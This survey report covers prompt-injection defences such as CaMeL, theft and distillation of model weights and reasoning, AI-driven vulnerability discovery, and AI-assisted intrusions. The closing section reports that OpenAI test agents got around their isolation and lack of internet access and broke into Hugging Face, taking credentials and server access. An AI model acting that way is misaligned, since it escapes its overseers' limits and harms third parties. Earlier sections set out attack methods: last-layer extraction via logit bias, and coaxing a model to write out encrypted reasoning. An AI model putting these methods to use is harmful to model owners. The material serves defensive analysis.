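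The 0% means that none of 1,290 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, and other kinds of attack might succeed more often. The coding result may also overstate the newer model's resistance, because the attacking program was optimised against earlier models. On the other hand, the program had 200 attempts at each scenario, more than a real attacker could usually make without being noticed.

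### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The third approach limits what can happen if a model follows a planted instruction. In April 2023 Willison proposed using two language models. One plans and acts but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads that text but can't act. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed this into a system called CaMeL in 2025.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to her colleague Ben. The planning model receives only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the reading model summarise it, and sends the result to Ben. Ordinary software then runs the program. If the email contains an instruction to forward the contracts, that instruction may mislead the reading model, but the reading model can't open or send anything,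 and the program has no step that forwards them. The worst the attacker can do is give Ben a misleading summary.

The separation alone wouldn't be enough if Alice asked the assistant to send a contract to the address given in the email. The attacker could still choose the address without changing her plan. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each action, it checks the labels against rules the company has written. If only staff may read the contract and the address belongs to an outsider, CaMeL blocks the message.

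Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives tasks to several others. It cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, even without any company rules. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent included untrusted text in its request to another, and the second agent's planner treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. No attacks succeeded after Peters-Gill and colleagues changed the system to send the request and the data separately, much as a parameterised query does.

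CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. In a separate test on industrial maintenance work, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding separation between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the planner has to write its program before anyone knows what the email or database contains. Developers also have to describe the format of each tool's output in advance.

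The attack figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the attacks were not adapted to each model. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warned that this did not prove it was safe. The better argument for CaMeL is that it protects the plan from changes without relying on a model to recognise an attack. However, according to the 2026 SC Media article, no mainstream agent product had adopted it.

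### Falling success rates

Developers have made measurable progress with training and filters. Anthropic reported that, on 1,130 attacks from a later round of the competition, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it tested its own models without additional safeguards, which the other companies' public services may have included.

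Newer models aren't automatically safer. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 29.7% of attempts, almost as often as against Opus 4.8, but in only 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. Results also depend heavily on the test. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) used artificial examples to test models that prepare compliance documents from technical files. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the older GPT-4o, and more than 83% against three small models whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs one of these small models gets little benefit from the progress at Anthropic or Google.

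By autumn 2026 people could rarely beat the best models in the public competition. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models when researchers reused the competition's attacks. But the researchers also used AI agents to search for new attacks, and concluded that more capable models might remain vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new three-week contest, sponsored by several developers, in which people attack agents set up the way companies deploy them.

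These figures are consistent with the NCSC's view, because a model can resist most attacks without having a boundary that text can't cross. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. David C therefore advised developers to limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds, and to monitor it for failed attempts. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, it may not be a good use for a language model. He feared that companies would otherwise repeat the history of SQL injection, when websites came to depend on databases years before most had fixed the flaw.

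## Copying and stealing large models, 2019–2026

A planted instruction that misleads an agent mostly harms the agent's users. The company that built the model also has to worry about someone copying it. A rival with a copy saves the cost of training, and a criminal can run the copy without the owner's filters or monitoring. Someone can copy a model by taking its file of weights or by training another model on its answers.

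### From staged release to leaked weights

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the others over the next nine months while watching for misuse. The full model, with 1.5 billion weights, came out in November. By then, two recent graduates had already trained their own version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so withholding the weights had not stopped outsiders from obtaining a similar model.

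Training soon became much more expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. But copying a finished model still costs almost nothing. A model with 65 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 130 GB and fits on a portable drive.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers for non-commercial use, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Any approved recipient could pass the files on, so nobody had to break into Meta. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall those already downloaded. In January 2024 an older model from the French company Mistral leaked in much the same way, through an employee of one of its early customers.

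An owner can't correct or withdraw a leaked model, or see what people do with it. Anyone with the weights can also mount white-box attacks on the model's safeguards.

### RAND's five security levels

In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND said he was worried less about existing models than about those of the next two years, which might matter to national security. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published RAND's full study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, the study identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. It then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

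| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | $10 million |
| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people read them and prepare for dishonest employees. It thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from government security agencies.

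Developers describe their security in general terms. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it had introduced more than 100 controls intended to stop criminal hackers from stealing its newest model's weights, but it did not claim that they would stop states or sophisticated insiders. This is roughly SL3 without protection against sophisticated insiders. OpenAI reportedly moved some technology to offline systems, required fingerprint scans and blocked unapproved outgoing connections, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* (2025). OpenAI did not answer TechRadar's questions.

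Outsiders can check little of this. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said the companies' actual security levels were not public and offered only an estimate. Several developers have passed independent audits against general standards such as ISO 27001. The auditors check whether a company follows sound security practices, but they don't try to steal the weights with the resources a state would have.

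Even when a model's weights are secure, someone can reveal the valuable methods and design knowledge behind it in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to attack this knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels for protecting it, because a company can't keep it in a single locked file.

### Confidential computing and limits on outgoing data

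A company can encrypt weights on a disk and while they travel over a network. But a processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator or intruder who controls the server may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing closes this gap with special hardware:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts the data it keeps in memory, using a key that never leaves the chip.
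2. It computes a hash of the software in that area and signs the hash with another key built into the chip.
3. The owner's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs.
4. If both are correct, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, and the protected software loads the model.

If an administrator swaps in a program that copies the weights, the hash changes and the program doesn't get the decryption key. Confidential computing is far faster than homomorphic encryption because the chip calculates with ordinary numbers inside the protected area, but the owner has to trust the chip and the approved software. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD systems. The attack requires physical access to the server. A thief with a stolen signing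 key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, so data centres that use confidential computing still need locks and guards.

Owners can also slow a thief down by limiting outgoing traffic, because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte. Copying it takes less than three hours over a connection that carries 100 MB a second, but more than 11 days if all outgoing traffic is limited to 1 MB a second, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit hardly affects customers, since a 1,000-word answer is about 6 KB and the slow connection can carry more than ten million such answers a day.

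This defence works only if every way out has a limit. Engineers sometimes need to move the weights to another data centre, and a thief may use that connection or carry out a drive. A thief can also store each weight in half a byte, which lowers the model's quality slightly and halves the time needed to copy the weights out. Anthropic's controls in 2025 included such limits.

### Recovering the last layer from its scores

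An attacker can recover some of a model's weights without breaking into the systems that store them. Tramèr and colleagues had copied small models by solving equations, but a large language model has far too many unknowns for this method. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) targeted only the last layer.

For a prompt $p$, a language model first computes a hidden vector $g(p)$ of $h$ numbers. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix $W$ to get a score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

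$$z = W\,g(p).$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. For example, the largest LLaMA model has 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers. The scores therefore can't vary freely. Consider a toy model with two hidden numbers, $a$ and $b$, and three tokens, whose scores are $a$, $b$ and $a+b$:

| Prompt | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 5 |
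| Third | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The third row is twice the first minus the second, and any further prompt also produces a mixture of the first two rows. Someone who sees only the scores can therefore tell that the model has two hidden numbers. With a real model, the attacker stacks the scores for thousands of prompts and counts the independent rows. Rounding errors prevent any row from being an exact mixture of the others, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the size of the independent patterns. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came after the 2,047th pattern.

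The same calculation recovers $W$ multiplied by an unknown $h\times h$ matrix $G$. A model with the last layer $WG$ and the hidden vectors $G^{-1}g(p)$ would give the same scores, so the attacker can't tell from the scores which of the two models the company is running.

Companies did not show customers all the scores. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's score, for instance to make the model avoid a word. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to bring other tokens into the top five. If a boost of 20 raised the log-probability of "zebra" to 8 above that of the token that would normally come first, it must have been 12 below without the boost. Each query could compare four tokens with the usual top token, and enough queries revealed all the scores.

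With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

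OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other options, stopping customers from using biases and log-probabilities in the same query. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can adjust the biases until the model's top-ranked token changes and work out the scores from that.

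The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the largest LLaMA, it would contain about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, where the calculations are no longer linear, and knew of no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation, which recovers no weights.

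### Distillation, from compression to imitation

Distillation, which Papernot and colleagues tried as a defence against adversarial examples, began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network, the student, to match the probabilities that a large one, the teacher, gave to every class. If $z_i$ is the teacher's score for class $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's probability for it (computed with the same $T$), the student minimises

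$$-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A larger $T$ gives more weight to the teacher's small probabilities. These help the student learn how the shapes of digits resemble each other, as when the teacher assigns an image of a 2 a small probability of being a 3. On a test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors, a small network trained in the usual way made 146, and a student of the same small size made 74.

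Developers still routinely distill models. The US think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that anyone can download. OpenAI offers its customers distillation tools.

Outsiders usually see only a language model's text, not its probabilities, but they can train a student model on that text just as they would on text from the web. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford bought 52,000 example answers from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA model, which cost less than $100 in computing. In the researchers' own small comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, did about as well as OpenAI's. Gudibande and colleagues (2023) tested such imitations more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* and found that the student models copied the teacher's confident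 style but gained little ability on tasks that the examples didn't cover.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps called a chain of thought before they answer, made distillation more valuable. The answer to a hard maths problem may be a single number, which teaches a student very little, but the steps show how to reach it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment on an open model with 32 billion weights. The model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition after training on examples from DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, compared with 47% when it instead learned by trial and error without a teacher.

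US developers generally hide these steps and show customers a summary. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared several ways of altering a model's output to hinder copying and found that only removing the reasoning had much effect. It cut the student model's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect its ability to write code, where the answer itself shows the method.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

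Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, says that adversarial distillation often means breaking the teacher's terms of use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges:

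| Company | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies got access through resellers with large networks of accounts, who replaced any account that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Accounts in the three campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a limit on heavy users would have missed many of them. Anthropic looked for many accounts sending variations of the same prompt, and attributed the campaigns to the companies using network addresses, the information attached to requests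 and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

These figures come from Anthropic, which made the accusation. It published totals and a typical prompt but no account records that an outsider could check. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and used the post to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China.

In April a White House official, Michael Kratsios, made similar accusations, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies'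 development.

The published part of their case doesn't establish that. DeepSeek has said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1% of that. That share could still matter a great deal, since fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand good examples can transform a model, but it couldn't replace the rest of the training. The advisory's dates also seem inconsistent. It lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and it dates R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had released that model's weights for anyone to use.

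Some evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own papers. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages and using them to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 to produce training data in a study published in 2025. These papers are good evidence that training on American models' answers was common and done openly, but they contain no information about fraudulent accounts.

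### Getting at the hidden reasoning

Copiers who want a model's intermediate steps have to get past the summary. OpenAI's service encrypts the model's reasoning, which keeps the customer from reading it, and sends it to the customer's software. The software returns it with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes people who got around this without breaking the encryption. They copied the encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out. This worked because the service decrypted the text with its key so that the model could use it.

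According to OpenAI figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity began on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, before OpenAI stopped it on 28 July. OpenAI did not say how many requests succeeded. It linked a central group to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. The evidence that the weakness was real is stronger, because independent researchers also found it. They got weaker models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write out the encrypted reasoning of stronger ones, and could not repeat this after reporting it to the companies.

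OpenAI then tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If somebody changes an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. The company also trained its models to refuse such requests and added classifiers that check inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reported an internal test with automated attacks that adapted to the defences. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. The success rate for attempts on the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

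OpenAI was right to use an adaptive test, but it designed and ran the test itself, and nobody else has confirmed the figures. At a success rate of 0.2%, about 32 of the 16,000 requests in July would have succeeded, compared with more than 8,600 at the old rate. Thirty-two traces are of little use for training a model, so a reduction this large would matter if it held up against real attackers.

Even if a model's reasoning were kept completely secret, its ordinary answers would still be available. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on coding and defensive security tasks, one with the teacher's exact reasoning and the other with the summaries that customers see. After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only when both students could use the largest amount of computing tested, and with less computing the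 student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skills, and the results don't support a much stronger claim.

Another defence is to give suspected copiers worse answers. The US agencies recommend altering the answers subtly, but they also report that the Chinese companies try to detect this by checking the quality of what they collect. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get the altered answers, and might not check them.

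Closing copiers' accounts may simply send them to another company. Anthropic said early evidence showed that copiers collected 90% to 99% less data after it added new safeguards. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI. No published records confirm those claims.

### Theft or ordinary competition

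China's commerce ministry called the US advisory groundless. It said that companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique by which models learn from one another (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times, 2026). It threatened countermeasures if the US government used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In talks in July, however, Chinese officials had said they were willing to act on proven theft.

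Critics in other countries also point out that American developers trained their models on other people's work without permission. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) mentions pirated books, text scraped from websites, and a report that an American laboratory had used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The comparison weakens any developer's objection to copying as such, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint that the Chinese companies lied about who they were to get access.

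Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but some ways of doing it may be. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a developer may have no copyright in its model's answers. US trade-secret law lets people study a lawfully obtained product to find out how it works, but it counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. That could cover false accounts or tricks that expose hidden reasoning. The published accusations mostly concern breaches of contract, and no court has ruled on them.

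Distillation can be defended as ordinary competition, because companies have always studied rivals' products and cheaper models benefit their users. Developers reply that copying the results of expensive research reduces the reward for doing it. They also argue that a distilled model can learn dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. This is a serious concern when the copier publishes the weights, because nobody can then add safeguards to every copy. But the concern applies equally to powerful open models trained without copying, so it is an argument about who should release such models. If the accusers' accounts are accurate, the strongest complaint against the campaigns is that they used deception.

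### Watermarks as evidence of copying

A model owner who suspects copying needs evidence that would convince others, and a resemblance between the models isn't enough. For example, a model's output may identify it as ChatGPT because it was trained on web pages containing ChatGPT's answers.

One kind of watermark is a backdoor that the owner adds by training the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it probably contains the owner's weights. Mistral's chief executive said the model that leaked from the company's customer had a watermark. The method works best when the model file itself was stolen. Further training can weaken the mark, and a student model that never sees the secret inputs during distillation may not learn the answers.

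To detect distillation, the owner can mark the model's text instead. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each token, and the model slightly favours green. Readers don't notice, but somebody with the key can count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 are green, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts.

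A student trained on enough of this text also starts to favour green tokens. Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, detected this with high confidence even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. A copier can remove much of the signal by having another model rewrite the answers before training. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite the teacher's reasoning either to add a watermark or to make it less useful for training.

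Even a clear result shows only that the student learned from the teacher's text, not who collected the text or whether they broke an agreement. Some of it may have come from customers who published their answers online. The owner also has to let an independent expert use the secret key, or the claim again rests only on the accuser's word.

### Legal duties to protect weights

Lawmakers have begun to require developers to guard their weights. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that house it. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Act doesn't define "adequate". Developers who follow a voluntary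 code of practice must say which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside hackers who don't work for a state.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, and to follow it. The act sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with weak protections as long as it describes them accurately. Developers must report certain serious incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

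## AI that finds software flaws, 2023–2026

A company protecting a model's weights depends on many ordinary programs, such as its servers' operating systems and the software that checks employees' passwords. A coding mistake in any of them can let an intruder reach the weights or the training data, however carefully the company has hardened the model. Security engineers call such a mistake a vulnerability and its repair a patch. A zero-day is a vulnerability that somebody can exploit before the software's maker has a patch for it.

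Finding vulnerabilities used to require scarce experts or fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Fuzzing involves no understanding of the program, so it often fails when an input must pass a strict check to reach the flaw. For example, a program that accepts only valid PDF files will immediately reject most randomly altered ones. A language model can read the code, work out what a valid file looks like and write one that reaches the suspect part of the program.

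### A contest for automatic repair

In August 2016 the US military's research agency held a hacking tournament in which all the players were machines, which DARPA (2016) described as the world's first. They attacked and defended programs written for the contest. In 2023 the agency started the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams used language models to build systems that find and patch flaws in real open-source software. In the final in August 2025, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, but the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results:

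| | Planted flaws | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Found by at least one system | 54 of 63 (86%) | 18 |
| Patched by at least one system | 43 of 63 (68%) | 11 |

The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. All 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched none of the six real flaws in programs written in C, a language common in operating systems.

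DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by Trail of Bits, the company that came second, counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof that a flaw exists or a judgment on somebody else's report, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total and found 72 different flaws, or about $5,000 per flaw. The largest rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws are much higher, at hundreds of thousands of dollars according to DARPA. A single team would spend less per flaw than the seven did together, since they often found the same flaws.

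*SoK*, a 2026 analysis written partly by competitors in the contest, tried to separate the language models' contribution from that of older methods. Fuzzing alone, under ideal conditions, found 34 of the planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing missed, and *SoK* attributes most of this improvement to the models' understanding of code. But reliability decided much of the ranking. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the final, while the winner, from a team led by researchers at Georgia Tech, kept running and scored almost 80% more than the runner-up.

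A patch can stop a program from crashing and still be wrong, for instance by blocking legitimate inputs. The analysis tested for this by running two simple patching agents on the planted flaws. Running the agents cost only about $341 in model use, but reviewers needed two person-weeks to check the patches by hand. They rejected some that had passed every automatic test.

Google was meanwhile using an agent called Big Sleep to look for flaws in widely used software. In November 2024 it reported that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a small database program built into most phones and web browsers, and that the developers had fixed it before the next official release. In July 2025 Google said the agent had found another SQLite flaw that attackers were preparing to use, although it gave few details about the attackers. A month later it announced 20 more flaws in open-source programs. Big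 Sleep found and reproduced these by itself, and a human expert checked each one before Google reported it.

### Early access for defenders

By spring 2026 the best models found flaws much faster than people could repair them. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to let them repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

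Some partners repaired their software quickly. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as a similar scan with an older Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

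The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software had a harder time. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 projects about 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and that only 97 (6%) had confirmed patches. The Alliance's other figure, that less than 1% of all 10,000 findings had been patched, is misleading because the 97 can't include all of Mozilla's 271, so the total number of repairs must have been higher. The programme was also only about six weeks old.

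In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a public-relations success and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without seeing the details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of a flaw that attackers could still use, but that reason weakens once most users have installed a patch.

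About five months into the programme, VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, checked Anthropic's claim of 421 repaired flaws against Anthropic's public list. The main list contained 82 entries from one public numbering system and 77 from another, and a separate file gave different totals. The mismatch prevents outsiders from confirming the claim but doesn't disprove it, because many repaired flaws never get a public number. VulnCheck still considered such models very valuable for finding flaws.

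### An espionage campaign and a simulated network

In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted the first reported espionage campaign run largely by AI. It accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The intruders got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent had done 80–90% of the work and that people had made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. It also said the agent had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

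Several security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic named no victims and left out technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could have used to look for the same intruders. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and an agent that does most of the routine work may do much less of the difficult work. The group relied mostly on widely available hacking tools. Anthropic could see what its own model had done, so its report is reasonable evidence that somebody used Claude for real intrusions, but weaker evidence about who was responsible or how much the agent improved on ordinary methods.

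The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

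In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, the newer version of Mythos would have a lead this large or larger over the older one nearly one time in five even if the two were equally good. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

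AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI could no longer measure the best models precisely, because it had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

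The simulated networks were easier targets than most real companies. AISI gave the models access to the networks at the start, nobody defended them, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

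In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. To find the models' limits, it ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and had broken into the company by 11 July.

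Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an anomaly detector, as IDES was meant to do in the 1980s, but it used language models to sort the alarms. It announced the attack on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it still didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and found that they already had been.

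The companies reported that the agents reached the following:

- **Customer data at Hugging Face.** The agents accessed five customer datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions for ExploitGym or a related test, according to a later timeline that Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quoted. They also read some records about searches. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or datasets.
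- **Hugging Face's internal systems.** The agents obtained credentials for several services and administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face checked the software it publishes and found no tampering.
- **OpenAI's research systems.** The agents gained full control of one group of research servers. OpenAI said they did not affect its customers' data or its products.
- **Other services.** OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four outside services, with credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet.

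The damage to Hugging Face's customers was small mainly because the agents were focused on the test. An intruder with the same access who wanted to steal private weights or replace popular models with malicious files might have done much more harm.

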